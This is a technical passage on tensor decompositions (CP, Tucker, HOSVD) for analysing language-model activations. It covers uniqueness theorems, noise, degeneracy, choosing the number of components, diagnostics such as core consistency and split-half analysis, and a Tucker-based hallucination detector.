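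Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not always necessary, as Rhodes (2009) notes in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*. It is necessary for two or three components, but larger decompositions can be unique without it. Suppose that in a fit with 100 components, the direction for "Romance language" is the sum of the directions for "French" and "Spanish", and that the profiles are otherwise as independent as possible. Those three directions are linearly dependent, so the k-rank of the hidden profiles drops from 100 to 2. Kruskal's sum is then 100 + 32 + 2 = 134, below the required 202.

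The decomposition is still unique. Kruskal also proved a less familiar theorem that partly replaces k-ranks with ordinary ranks, restated in *Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of Third-Order Tensors* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2013). The hidden profiles still have rank 99. The theorem requires the k-rank of one mode plus the ranks of the other two to be at least 202, and here the layers, prompts and hidden dimensions give 32 + 100 + 99 = 231. For those other two modes, it also requires the k-rank of each plus the rank of the other to be at least 102. The smaller of these sums is 2 + 100 = 102, which is just enough. *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) extends this idea and can establish uniqueness in cases that the original theorem doesn't cover. This matters for language models because related features may well have related directions.

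### Random profiles and trained networks

Most arrays have unique decompositions well beyond Kruskal's limit. "Most" here means that if we draw every entry of every profile at random from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, the probability that the decomposition is not unique is zero. Such decompositions are called generically unique. Exceptions exist, for example when two layer profiles are proportional, but a random draw is as unlikely to produce one as a random point in a square is to land exactly on the diagonal.

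A single example can be enough to prove generic uniqueness. The profiles that fail a suitable test satisfy certain polynomial equations, and if one choice of profiles violates those equations, the set of solutions has zero volume. In *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank*, Chiantini and Ottaviani (2011) used this to settle small cases by computer with randomly chosen profiles, then extended the results to larger arrays by induction. They also restated an earlier condition due to De Lathauwer, which Domanov and De Lathauwer improved on in 2014. Flores, Usevich and Brie (2025) state a bound that goes further still in *Coupled tensor models for probability mass function estimation*.

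Here are the conditions for an array of size a × b × c, with a ≤ b ≤ c:

| Result | Condition | Largest R for 32 × 1,000 × 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Kruskal, with the largest possible k-ranks | min(a, R) + min(b, R) + min(c, R) ≥ 2R + 2 | 1,030 |
| De Lathauwer | R ≤ c and R(R − 1) ≤ a(a − 1)b(b − 1)/2 | 4,096 |
| Domanov and De Lathauwer | R ≤ c and R ≤ (a − 1)(b − 1) | 4,096 |
| Chiantini and Ottaviani | R ≤ pq/4, where p and q are a and b rounded down to powers of two | 4,096 |
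| Bound given by Flores and colleagues | R ≤ abc/(a + b + c − 2) − c | 21,474 |

The bounds agree at 4,096 partly by coincidence. De Lathauwer's condition and the one from 2014 stop there because the hidden mode has length 4,096. Chiantini and Ottaviani's bound doesn't depend on that length, but it is 32 × 512 / 4, which is also 4,096. Several of these theorems are about complex arrays, but Flores and colleagues note that generic uniqueness for complex arrays implies generic uniqueness for real arrays of the same size.

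No uniqueness theorem can go much further. After allowing for rescaling, each component has 32 + 1,000 + 4,096 − 2 = 5,126 free numbers. With more than 25,570 components, the decomposition has more free numbers than the array has entries, and Chiantini and Ottaviani show that a typical array then has infinitely many decompositions. Sparse autoencoder dictionaries can exceed this size. Uniqueness can also fail below this limit. A typical 4 × 4 × 4 array of rank 6 has exactly two decompositions, although counting free numbers does not rule out a unique one.

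Features in a trained network are not random, and their profiles can be proportional, a case that generic uniqueness theorems do not cover. If layer 5 writes two features into the residual stream and no later layer changes them, both have a layer profile that is zero before layer 5 and constant from then on, so the two profiles are proportional. The analyst's choice of prompts can cause the same problem. If every French prompt in the sample is a formal letter, "French" and "formal" will have proportional prompt profiles. Exactly proportional profiles may be rare in a real network, but nearly proportional ones are not, and with noisy data they cause almost as much trouble.

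An analyst can't use a generic theorem to determine whether a particular fit is an exception. *Decompositions and Terracini loci of cubic forms of low rank* (2023) notes that little is known about the explicit condition that separates typical cases from exceptional ones. There has been some progress on conditions that a computer can check. *An efficient uniqueness theorem for overcomplete tensor decomposition* (2024) gives one that typical arrays with n × n slices meet for up to 4n/3 components, and *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* (2024) lists several more. For a fit with a few hundred components, however, it is simpler to look for proportional profiles directly.

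### Two features with the same layer profile

If layer 5 writes two features and no later layer changes them, their joint contribution to a three-way array of prompts, layers and hidden dimensions is one table of prompts by hidden dimensions, multiplied at each layer by a single number. The usual rotation ambiguity applies to this table, with two free parameters no matter how many layers the analyst includes.

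Domanov and De Lathauwer list a k-rank of at least 2 in every mode among the necessary conditions for a unique three-way decomposition, so the decomposition is not unique when two profiles in any mode are proportional. Together with Harshman's version of the early theorem, this means that a fit whose prompt profiles and hidden profiles are each linearly independent is unique if and only if no two of its layer profiles are proportional.

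The position mode can separate the two features. Take the two-layer example again, with both components doubling from layer 1 to layer 2, and record two token positions instead of one. Suppose that the first component is equally strong at both positions and the second is three times as strong at position 2. In layer 1, the matrices for the two positions are

Y₁ = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and Y₂ = [[1, 3], [0, 3]].

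Now Y₂Y₁⁻¹ = [[1, 2], [0, 3]], which has eigenvalues 1 and 3 and eigenvectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). The eigenvectors are the correct hidden profiles, so comparing positions recovers what comparing layers could not. Kruskal's condition for four modes is also satisfied. The k-ranks are 2 for prompts, 2 for hidden dimensions, 2 for positions and 1 for layers, and their sum of 7 is the minimum for two components.

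The same reasoning applies to larger fits. Treating every combination of layer and position as a single index turns the four-way array into a three-way one. Two components have proportional profiles in the combined mode only if both their layer profiles and their position profiles are proportional. If the prompt and hidden profiles are linearly independent, the decomposition is therefore unique when, for every pair of components, either the layer profiles or the position profiles are not proportional. An analyst who keeps only the last token of each prompt, or averages over positions, has to rely on the layer profiles alone. But using positions this way requires each component to have the same position profile in every prompt, which is a strong assumption for ordinary text.

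If the positions don't separate the pair either, the analyst can still recover the plane that the two hidden directions span (Harshman and Lundy's rule) and the table that the two features contribute together. *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem* (2025) builds on this by splitting an array into matrices, each multiplied by a vector, instead of into single components. It proves that such a decomposition can be unique when the ordinary one is not. A second auditor would find the same plane, so an auditor could remove it from the activations and test the effect, but removing "the first feature" alone would not be a well-defined experiment.

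The profiles in one mode can also be unique when the others are not. Borsoi, Usevich and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Coupled Tensor Decomposition for Multimodal Data Fusion*, quote a theorem for this case. If no profile in C is zero and

k_A + k_B + rank(C) ≥ 2R + 2,

then C is essentially unique, whatever happens to A and B. (Kruskal had stated results of this type, but they contained errors that later authors corrected.) Take a fit with 100 components, linearly independent prompt and hidden profiles, and one proportional pair of layer profiles. For the layer mode the sum is 100 + 100 plus the rank of the layer profiles, so any rank of 2 or more is enough. All 100 layer profiles are then unique. For the hidden mode, the sum is 100 + 1 + 100 = 201, one short of the required 202, and the hidden profiles of the pair are indeed ambiguous.

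So the analyst would know exactly how the two features strengthen and weaken across the layers, but not their directions. The directions would be more useful for an audit, because suppressing one of the features requires knowing its direction.

### Noise

All these theorems assume that the components reproduce the array exactly. Real fits leave an error, and noise makes the exact conditions too easy to meet. Two layer profiles that should be proportional will differ slightly after a fit, so they count as independent in the k-rank. The decomposition is then formally unique, but noise may have determined its components.

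A small change to the two-layer example shows how bad this can be. Let the second component grow by a factor of 2.02 instead of 3, while the first still doubles. The eigenvalues are 2 and 2.02, so the decomposition is unique. Now suppose that the lower-left entry of X₂ has a measurement error of 0.02, which is 1% of the typical entry. The product becomes

X₂X₁⁻¹ = [[2, 0.02], [0.02, 2]],

which has eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). One hidden profile is still correct, but the other has turned by 45 degrees, from (1, 0) to (1, −1). With the original growth factor of 3, the same error moves it only to (1, −0.02), about one degree away.

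*Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* (Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan, 2013) uses a stricter k-rank to handle nearly dependent profiles. This robust k-rank counts a set of profiles as independent only if its smallest singular value is at least 1/τ, for a chosen τ. The smallest singular value is the length of the shortest weighted sum of the profiles, with squared weights that sum to 1. It is zero for dependent profiles and close to zero for nearly dependent ones. Scaled to length 1, the layer profiles (1, 2) and (1, 3) have a smallest singular value of about 0.1, while (1, 2) and (1, 2.02) have about 0.003. If τ is 20, the threshold is 0.05, so the first pair has robust k-rank 2 and the second has robust k-rank 1.

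Kruskal's inequality gives a stronger result with robust k-ranks in place of ordinary ones. If a decomposition into R components satisfies it, any other decomposition into R components that produces nearly the same array must have nearly the same profiles, apart from order and scaling. The paper also proves a version for more than three modes, in which the robust k-ranks must again sum to at least 2R + N − 1.

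Earlier proofs of Kruskal's theorem did not extend to noisy data. They compared two decompositions through a chain of steps, and the error could grow at each step by a factor of about τ times the length of the mode. Because the number of steps equals the k-rank, the original error would have to be exponentially small in the k-rank for the result to be meaningful. Bhaskara and colleagues found an argument that avoids this growth, so the permitted error shrinks only polynomially as R, τ and the size of the array increase.

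Even the polynomial bound requires very precise activations. To guarantee profiles within a distance ε′ of the true ones, the two arrays must agree to within ε′ divided by R⁶ and by several further factors. With 100 components, R⁶ is 10¹². Storing activations as 16-bit numbers causes rounding errors of around a thousandth of each value, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a fit of this size. It is a worst-case result, though, and ordinary noise may do far less harm. The theorem is useful in practice because it shows that an analyst should check how far apart the profiles are, not just whether they are exactly proportional.

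A unique decomposition can also be hard to find. Domanov and De Lathauwer show that standard matrix operations suffice whenever Kruskal's condition holds and the data are exact. With noisy data, an optimization method can start from the result of an eigenvalue method instead of random numbers, according to *Sparse Approximation via Polynomial Equations* (2026). Theorists have also found algorithms with guarantees for noisy data. *Undercomplete Decomposition of Symmetric Tensors in Linear Time* (2024) covers only the special case in which each component has the same profile in every mode and the profiles are independent, and it requires noise that shrinks faster than any polynomial as the problem grows. The algorithm of Bhaskara and colleagues tolerates more noise, but its running time grows exponentially with R², so it is too slow for 100 components.

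The robust theorem also requires the profiles in both decompositions to stay below a fixed length, which exact uniqueness does not. Without this limit, a comparison under noise would have to include fits in which two very large components almost cancel each other. Alternating least squares sometimes produces such fits.

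## Choosing the number of components and recognising a bad fit

The uniqueness theorems take the number of components, R, as given, but the analyst has to choose it. This choice matters little in PCA, because adding a component leaves the earlier ones unchanged. CP needs a new fit for every R, as Tan and Meyer point out, and the components may change each time. Comparing every R from 1 to 100, with ten random starts each, takes 1,000 fits.

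A fit with too few components misses or merges patterns, while one with too many splits real patterns or describes noise. *Species Sensitivity Distribution revisited* (2026), a statistical study of how toxic chemicals affect different species, still describes choosing the number of components, R, as difficult. Some studies of jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training) fix R at 20.

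### The CP rank is hard to compute and not very useful

No fast general method is known for finding the CP rank, the smallest number of components that reproduces the array exactly, which would be an obvious choice for R. In 1990 the computer scientist Johan Håstad showed how to turn a logic puzzle called 3SAT into an array. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three variables. As Hillar and Lim (2009) explain in *Most tensor problems are NP-hard*, a puzzle with 10 variables and 40 clauses becomes a 92 × 30 × 70 array, which has a CP rank of at most 120 if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast way to compute CP rank would therefore give a fast way to solve 3SAT and every other problem in the class NP. Hillar and Lim show that this also holds when the profiles can contain any real numbers.

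This result concerns the worst case, and real data might be easier. But the exact rank would be of little use anyway, because an exact decomposition must also reproduce the noise. Noise alone gives an array of 1,000 prompts × 32 layers × 4,096 hidden dimensions a CP rank above 25,000. The analyst wants far fewer components, enough to capture the structure but not the noise.

### Components that cancel

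For some arrays and some values of R, there is no best fit at all. Take two prompts, two layers and two hidden dimensions. In layer 1, the first prompt has the activation vector (0, 1) and the second has (1, 0). In layer 2, they have (1, 0) and (0, 0). The eigenvector calculation from the previous section gives

X₂X₁⁻¹ = [[0, 1], [0, 0]],

which has only one eigenvector, up to length. Two components would require two, so the CP rank is at least 3, and three components are enough.

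Two components can still come as close to the data as one likes. For a chosen number n, the first component has the profile (1, 1/n) in every mode and is multiplied by n, and the second has the profile (1, 0) in every mode and is multiplied by −n. With n = 10, their sum matches four of the eight numbers exactly. The other four should all be 0, but three come out as 0.1 and one as 0.01.

This leaves a squared error of about 1% of the data's sum of squares. With n = 100 it is 0.01%, and the error keeps falling as n grows, so there is no best pair of components. At n = 100, the two components are about 100 times the size of a typical entry, with opposite signs and almost the same profiles.

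This example comes from de Silva and Lim's *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*, which proves that an array drawn at random has a nonzero probability of having no best fit with two components. No 2 × 2 × 2 array of rank 3 has a best two-component fit. Changing the measure of error doesn't prevent the problem, but it never arises for matrices or for fits with a single component.

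An algorithm that runs into this problem, known as degeneracy, keeps improving the fit slightly while some components grow without limit. *CP Degeneracy in Tensor Regression* (2020) proves that the profiles also become nearly linearly dependent, and warns that the numbers can overflow if the analyst sets no maximum number of rounds. A simple check is to compute the cosine between two components' profiles in each mode and multiply the cosines. A product close to −1 means the components nearly cancel. For the pair above, the product is −0.985 at n = 10.

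Degeneracy also occurs in neural networks. *Stable Low-rank Tensor Decomposition for Compression of Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) fitted 500 components to the weights of one of the last layers of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. Some components were very large and cancelled each other, and their total squared size rose steeply with the number of components, R. In an audit, a pair of cancelling components would look like two strong features with opposite effects, although neither is meaningful without the other.

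Large cancelling components can also be temporary. Algorithms slow down in what specialists call a swamp, where the profiles in every mode are almost collinear, according to *Tensor decompositions and algorithms, with applications to tensor learning* (2021). Some runs get out, so it makes sense to try more iterations and other starting points before lowering R. A penalty on the size of the profiles guarantees that a best fit exists, but the components then depend partly on the strength of the penalty. Forbidding negative entries in every mode also guarantees a best fit, because nothing can cancel. However, activations need hidden profiles with both signs, and components can still cancel when only the prompt and layer profiles are non-negative, as in the example above.

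### Fit against the number of components

The oldest approach is to plot the error against R and look for an elbow, where further components stop helping much. Timmerman and Kiers (2000), in *Three-mode principal components analysis*, turned this into a rule called DIFFIT. They designed it for Tucker models, but it is easy to adapt to CP:

1. Fit the model for each R and record the share of the squared data that it explains.
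2. Compute the gain from each added component, and keep only gains at least as large as all later ones.
3. Divide each remaining gain by the next one.
4. Discard values of R whose gain is below a threshold, and choose the one with the highest ratio.

Suppose fits with one to six components explain 40, 62, 74, 77, 79 and 80% of the data. The gains are 40, 22, 12, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the ratios of each gain to the next are 1.8, 1.8, 4, 1.5 and 2. The largest ratio is at three components, so that is the number DIFFIT gives.

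The convex hull method plots each model's fit against its number of free parameters, keeps only the models on the upper edge of the convex hull, and selects the one at the sharpest bend. In CP, every component adds the same number of parameters, so this is nearly the same as looking for the bend in a plot of fit against the number of components.

Both methods need accurate fits. If the run with four components gets stuck at a poor solution, the improvement from the fourth component looks too small and three components look better than they are. Timmerman and Kiers also warn that DIFFIT can be too rigid, and advise looking at the runners-up. Often there is no clear elbow. *Tensor decomposition of TMS-induced EEG oscillations reveals data-driven profiles* analyzed brain responses to magnetic stimulation, and explained variance levelled off at three components. The frequency profiles also supported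 three, but the spatial profiles were consistent with three or four, and the time profiles were inconclusive. A language model with thousands of features of gradually decreasing strength may produce a smooth curve with no elbow.

### Core consistency

A model can fit well and still violate the CP structure, as the cancelling pair does. Bro and Kiers (2003) proposed a check for this called core consistency. It uses the Tucker model, in which any prompt profile can combine with any layer profile and any hidden profile, and a small array called the core holds the weight of each combination. CP is the special case in which the core has ones where all indices are equal and zeros elsewhere.

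To run the check, the analyst keeps the fitted CP profiles, finds the core g that fits the data best with them, and measures how far it is from the ideal core i:

core consistency = 100 × (1 − Σ (g_pqr − i_pqr)² / R).

For R = 2 and three modes, the core has eight entries. Suppose the two that should be 1 are 0.9 and 1.1, and the six that should be 0 are 0.3, −0.2 and four zeros. The squared differences sum to 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.15, so the core consistency is 100 × (1 − 0.15/2) = 92.5.

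The cancelling pair scores far worse, at −300. When the factors n and −n are multiplied into the hidden profiles, the entries that should be 1 are 0 and 3, and three of the entries that should be 0 are 1 or −1, so the squared differences add up to 8. The score is the same for every n, even when the pair explains 99.99% of the data.

The usual procedure, described in *The core consistency of a compressed tensor* (2018), is to compute the core consistency for a range of R and take the largest R at which it is still high. The value for R = 1 is always 100 (*Automatic Unsupervised Tensor Mining with Quality Assessment*, 2015), so it is uninformative. Analysts disagree about what counts as high. The software company Eigenvector treats values well below 70 to 90 as suspect. A study of drugs in urine, *PARAFAC-Assisted Excitation–Emission Matrix Fluorescence for Minimal-Preparation Co-Determination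 of Norfloxacin and Metoclopramide*, accepted models above 85 and rejected those below 50. Liu, So and colleagues found that the best threshold depends on the amount of noise (*Core consistency diagnostic aided by reconstruction error for accurate enumeration*, 2013).

The formula also varies. TensorLy's *Model evaluation*, part of a Python package's documentation, allows dividing the sum by the squared size of the fitted core instead of by R. The cancelling pair then scores 33 instead of −300, so a threshold means little unless the analyst states which version of the formula it applies to.

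*tHoops* (2017), which used the method on basketball data, points out that a low core consistency can mean either that R is wrong or that the data do not have CP structure for any R. The check can also reject good models. Halberg, Bevilacqua and Rinnan (2023) argued in *Is core consistency a too conservative diagnostic?* that it may be too cautious for complex samples such as food and drink. Bro and Kiers themselves wrote that the theory behind it was incomplete.

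Core consistency is especially poorly suited to large fits. With 100 components and four modes, the core has 100 million entries. If each differs from its ideal value by only 0.001, the squared differences add up to 100, which equals the number of components, so the core consistency is 0. In a three-way fit with three components, the same deviation would leave it above 99.99.

### Measuring whether two components match

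Other methods check whether the same components appear again in a second fit, which requires a measure of similarity. The congruence coefficient of two profiles x and y is their cosine:

φ = Σ x_i y_i / √(Σ x_i² · Σ y_i²).

For example, the layer profiles (1, 3, 4, 2) and (1, 2, 4, 3) have a congruence of 29/30, or about 0.97. Urbano Lorenzo-Seva and Jos ten Berge asked people who use factor analysis to judge how similar pairs of factors were. From the answers, they suggested that a congruence of 0.85 to 0.94 indicates fair similarity and that two factors with a congruence above 0.95 can count as equal.

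These thresholds mean different things in different modes. Unlike a correlation, the congruence coefficient does not subtract averages, so profiles with only positive entries tend to score high. A rising layer profile (1, 2, 3, 4) and a flat one (1, 1, 1, 1) reach 0.91, although they describe different behaviour. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional hidden space rarely exceed 0.05, so a score of 0.85 in that mode is strong evidence that the directions are related. Even 0.95 can be too low for an experiment, because an auditor who removes a direction that has a cosine of 0.95 with the correct one leaves about 10% of the feature's squared size.

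The factor match score combines the modes into one number. For each pair of matched components from two fits, the congruences are multiplied across modes, and the score is the average of these products. The pairing used is the one that gives the highest score. If one pair has congruences of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99 and another has 0.96, 0.90 and 0.95, the products are 0.94 and 0.82 and the score is 0.88. Some versions also lower the score when the paired components differ in size. TLViz, a Python package for inspecting CP fits, includes functions for both measures in its *Factor tools*.

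The score multiplies congruences across modes, so adding modes tends to lower it. Four congruences of 0.95 multiply to 0.81, so components that count as equal in every mode can miss a threshold of 0.85. Averaging over components can also hide failures. With 100 components, a score of 0.9 can occur when all of them match fairly well, or when 90 match perfectly and 10 do not match at all. An audit that depends on one component should report that component's congruences.

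Chemists use congruence to match components across laboratories. OpenFluor, an online library, holds excitation and emission spectra from published CP analyses of fluorescence data. A chemist uploads the spectra of a new component and gets back the published components whose congruence with it exceeds a chosen threshold, often 0.95, in both modes. This works because all laboratories measure spectra on the same wavelength scale. The sample profiles are not compared, since each laboratory has its own samples. A match shows that the spectra are alike, but different substances or mixtures can have similar spectra.

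Two auditors of the same language model could compare layer and hidden profiles in the same way, even if they used different prompts. They could not do this across two different models, because hidden coordinate 7 in one does not correspond to hidden coordinate 7 in the other.

### Split-half analysis

Split-half analysis uses this kind of matching to choose R. For activations, the analyst randomly divides the prompts into two halves, fits each half separately for every R, and compares the results. TLViz's *Split-half analysis for selecting the number of components* excludes from the comparison the profiles of the split mode, which refer to different items, and the component sizes, which depend on the sample. The analyst then picks the largest R for which the remaining profiles still agree.

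TensorLy's *plot split half analysis* applies split-half analysis to bicycle hire in Oslo, with one year of data in each half. Three components appear in both years, but the agreement between years drops sharply when the model uses four.

Split-half analysis tends to miss rare features. If only four prompts contain a feature, all four have a one-in-eight chance of landing in the same half, and the other half then can't be used to confirm it. TLViz's *Replicability analysis* reduces this problem by leaving out many smaller subsets, one at a time. It cites a 2024 paper by Halberg and colleagues that proposed resampling as a measure of model complexity.

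Agreement between the two halves of the data also doesn't rule out a flaw that both share. If every French prompt is a formal letter, both halves will contain the same inseparable mixture of "French" and "formal".

### Held-out entries

Another test is to hide some of the tensor's entries during the fit and see how well the decomposition predicts them. *Extracting and Analyzing Rail Crossing Behavior Signatures from Videos using Tensor Methods* (2026) hid a random 10%. The software must treat hidden entries as unknown, not as zeros. Hong and colleagues show that this is simple to do by leaving those entries out of the error that the fit minimises. As R grows, the prediction error on the hidden entries should fall while the new components describe real patterns and rise once they describe noise.

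The rail study combined this test with core consistency, the error curve and inspection of the components. With three components, the model did not capture differences between drivers' behaviour at the same location. With five, some components overlapped so much that they were hard to tell apart.

For activations, choosing R by how well the fit predicts held-out entries would probably lead to a very large R. The Llama array has about 32,000 entries for every number in a fit with 100 components, so there is little risk of overfitting, and almost any real pattern will improve the predictions. Held-out entries are also easier to predict because most of what the residual stream contains at layer 10 is still there at layer 11. The test measures only prediction, which components can improve without being stable enough to interpret.

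Standard criteria that penalize extra parameters, such as AIC and BIC, are not a ready substitute because they require a likelihood, and Hong and colleagues note that the usual squared error is no longer strictly a likelihood.

### Starting with too many components

Automatic relevance determination starts with more components than the analyst expects to need and removes the surplus during the fit. Each component has its own size penalty, which the method estimates along with the profiles. A component that explains little shrinks, which raises its penalty and shrinks it further until it disappears.

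Pruning components automatically during the fit replaces the choice of R with assumptions about the noise. If the assumed noise level is too low, surplus components remain because they fit noise in the data. If it is too high, weak but real components are removed. A component may also be removed early in the fit, before its pattern has stabilised.

*Group Sparse-based Tensor CP Decomposition* (2025) uses a related penalty that removes whole components. One test used chemical measurements of a medicinal root with three known components. The paper's methods performed about as well as existing ones when started with three components, but only the paper's methods predicted the concentrations satisfactorily when started with five or seven. One of the existing methods found the right spectra but split one component's concentration into equal parts, which an auditor could mistake for several features.

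### Local minima and random starts

Even when a decomposition is unique, the algorithm may miss it by stopping at a local minimum, where no small change improves the fit although a better one exists elsewhere. Hillar and Lim prove that finding even the best single component is NP-hard, so no known fast method can confirm in general that a fit is the best possible. Analysts therefore run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the fit with the lowest error, as TensorLy's *plot bike plotly* does with five starts for the Oslo data.

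The discarded runs can also help show whether the components are unique. If several runs reach the same error with different profiles, the data do not determine the components, perhaps because two layer profiles are proportional. If the errors differ, the worse runs have stopped early or reached local minima, so differences between their profiles can't be used to judge uniqueness.

Frequent local minima can suggest that R is wrong. In simulations with Tucker models, Timmerman and Kiers found no local minima when they used the correct numbers of components, and found more as the numbers got further from the correct values. Computing the starting values from the data led to fewer local minima than choosing them at random.

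Some recent studies use agreement across runs to choose R. *Multi-context principal component analysis* (2026), which decomposes covariances from several contexts, takes the largest R for which the components are consistent. *Tensor analysis for lipid transport* (2026) runs each fit from 15 random starts, clusters similar components, and chooses R = 2 using three measures. Agreement across runs can't replace split-half analysis, because all runs use the same data, and components that are identical in every run may still change with a new set of prompts.

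The lipid study describes the choice of R as a trade-off between broad patterns and the specific behaviour of small groups. Activations may likewise have no single correct R, with different values describing them in more or less detail. An analyst can match components across values of R. A "French" component that appears at R = 50, 51 and 60, with a congruence above 0.95 between matches, is better supported than one that appears only at R = 50.

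## The Tucker decomposition and what it leaves undetermined

The core consistency check relies on the Tucker decomposition, which lets the vectors of one mode combine freely with those of the others. For three modes, the formula is

x_ijk ≈ Σ_p Σ_q Σ_r g_pqr a_ip b_jq c_kr.

The columns of A, B and C are the basis vectors of the three modes, and the weights g_pqr form the core.

The analyst can choose a different number of basis vectors for each mode. For example, a decomposition of the four-way Llama array could use 50 basis vectors for prompts, 10 for positions, 8 for layers and 100 for hidden dimensions. The basis vectors would then contain 461,136 numbers and the core another 400,000 (50 × 10 × 8 × 100). A fifth mode with 10 basis vectors would make the core ten times as large.

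This flexibility helps with features whose direction changes across layers. For the "French" feature that switches from direction u to direction v after layer 16, CP needs two components. Tucker needs one basis vector for the French prompts, two for the early and late layers, and two for u and v. The core then has two non-zero entries, one combining French prompts, early layers and u, and the other combining French prompts, late layers and v.

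### Rotating the factors and the core

Because of this flexibility, the Tucker decomposition has the same rotation ambiguity as matrix methods. Tarasov and colleagues explain that an analyst can replace the basis vectors A with AS, for any invertible matrix S, and multiply the core by S⁻¹ along the same mode. The two changes cancel, so the fit stays the same.

The two-layer example from the section on uniqueness, which has two components with hidden profiles (1, 0) and (1, 1), illustrates this. With the CP profiles as basis vectors, the core has two entries equal to 1 and six equal to 0. If the analyst replaces the hidden vector (1, 1) with (0, 1), a third core entry has to become 1, because (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The decomposition still reproduces all eight numbers. The analyst could also use the raw coordinates as basis vectors in every mode, and the core would then equal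 the data.

Every mode has its own S. For the Llama fit above, this leaves 12,496 free parameters after allowing for rescaling. None of them changes the subspace spanned by a mode's basis vectors, and *Efficient Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (2014) notes that an unconstrained Tucker decomposition essentially estimates only these subspaces. Two auditors can therefore check whether they found the same 100-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, or whether a proposed direction for "French" lies inside it. They can't determine whether hidden basis vector 7 stands for French, because another basis without that vector fits equally well.

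### The higher-order SVD

The standard way to compute a Tucker decomposition is the higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD), which Lieven De Lathauwer, Bart De Moor and Joos Vandewalle described in 2000. For an array of 1,000 prompts × 32 layers × 4,096 hidden dimensions, it works as follows:

1. Unfold the array with prompts as rows, which gives a 1,000 × 131,072 matrix. Compute its leading left singular vectors, the orthogonal vectors that capture most of the squared data, and keep as many as desired.
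2. Do the same with layers as rows (32 × 4,096,000) and with hidden dimensions as rows (4,096 × 32,000).
3. Multiply the original array along each mode by the transpose of that mode's basis. The result is the core.

The Tucker decomposition avoids many of the difficulties of fitting CP. The HOSVD needs no random starts, and adding a basis vector leaves the earlier ones unchanged. A best Tucker fit always exists. The HOSVD fit is not quite as good, but for three modes its squared error is at most three times the smallest possible, and alternating least squares can reduce that error.

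The HOSVD also returns a single answer, apart from signs and ties, but only by convention. It requires the basis vectors to be orthogonal, which limits S to rotations and reflections, and it sorts them by how much of the data they capture, which selects one of the remaining options. PCA resolves the ambiguity of matrix factors in the same way.

In the two-layer example, one component doubles from layer 1 to layer 2 and the other triples. The first layer vector from the HOSVD is (0.34, 0.94), which increases by a factor of 2.74 between the layers and captures 99.7% of the sum of squares. The second is (0.94, −0.34), which changes sign. The CP profiles describe how each component changes between the layers, but neither HOSVD vector does.

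### Leaving some modes uncompressed

A Tucker decomposition doesn't have to compress every mode. Tarasov and colleagues list the usual names for the variants on three-mode arrays, where Tucker-3 compresses all three modes, Tucker-2 compresses two, and Tucker-1 compresses one. Tucker-1 amounts to a truncated SVD of one unfolding.

Tucker-2 suits activations when the analyst wants a short description of each prompt. Let X_i be the matrix of layers by hidden dimensions for prompt i. With a layer basis U and a hidden basis V, both orthonormal and shared by all prompts, the description of the prompt is

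G_i = U′X_iV.

With 5 layer vectors and 64 hidden vectors, G_i has 320 entries, while X_i has 131,072. Computing G_i for a new prompt takes two matrix multiplications and no refitting. Any labels given to the rows and columns of G_i still depend on the choice of basis.

### Simpler cores and constrained factors

Since rotation doesn't change the fit, analysts can use it to make the core easier to read. They look for mixing matrices that leave a few large entries in the core and many close to zero. This is Thurstone's simple structure applied to the core, and Harshman's objection to simple structure applies too. Some zeros can also be created whatever the data look like. Multiplying an r × r × r core by the inverse of any invertible slice turns that slice into an identity matrix, which has 90 zeros when r = 10, so the presence of some zeros is not enough to show structure.

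CP is the extreme case, in which the core is zero everywhere off the diagonal. In an r × r × r core, r³ − r entries must be zero, and the three mixing matrices have 3(r² − r) free parameters. For r = 2 both numbers are 6, and only some arrays allow a diagonal core. For r = 10 they are 990 and 270, so mixing can't make an arbitrary core diagonal. A diagonal core that fits well is therefore a real property of the data. CP can be unique because further mixing would generally make off-diagonal entries non-zero again. But the mixing matrices must be free to change angles. The hidden profiles (1, 0) and (1, 1) are not at right angles, so no rotation of an HOSVD basis will produce them.

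Constraints on the basis vectors can also remove the ambiguity. *Efficient Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* combines non-negativity with sparsity for this purpose, but reports no known earlier theoretical analysis of when the result is unique. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (2025) gives stronger conditions. One option is separability, which for the prompt mode means that each basis vector is the only one present in at least one prompt. A weaker option requires only that the zeros be spread widely enough. The core must also have slices or unfoldings of full rank, and the analyst must choose the solution whose core has the smallest volume, a measure based on determinants.

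These conditions fit activations poorly. The theorems require non-negative basis vectors in every mode, whereas directions in the residual stream need both positive and negative entries. Separability would also require prompts that each contain a single pattern. An auditor might write such prompts for a few known features, but not for unknown ones.

### LOTUS: detecting hallucinations from Tucker cores

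Subspaces can be useful even if nobody can interpret the individual basis vectors. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) used Tucker-2 in their method, LOTUS, to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but factually wrong answers. They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

Each model gave ten answers to every question in four sets: TruthfulQA (817 questions), TriviaQA (9,960), NQ-Open (3,610) and TyDiQA-GP (440). Automatic measures of similarity to reference answers decided which answers counted as correct. LOTUS then processed each answer in four steps:

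1. Take the activations of the answer's tokens in layers 15 to 23.
2. Summarize each hidden dimension over the tokens in three ways: its maximum, its 5th and 95th percentiles, and the same percentiles of its change from one layer to the next. This avoids having to match token positions between answers.
3. Project each summary onto a layer basis and a feature basis. A truncated HOSVD computes these from the training answers without using the labels.
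4. Join the three cores, which have 5 × 64, 5 × 64 and 4 × 64 entries, into a list of 896 features. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, learns from labelled answers to predict hallucinations.

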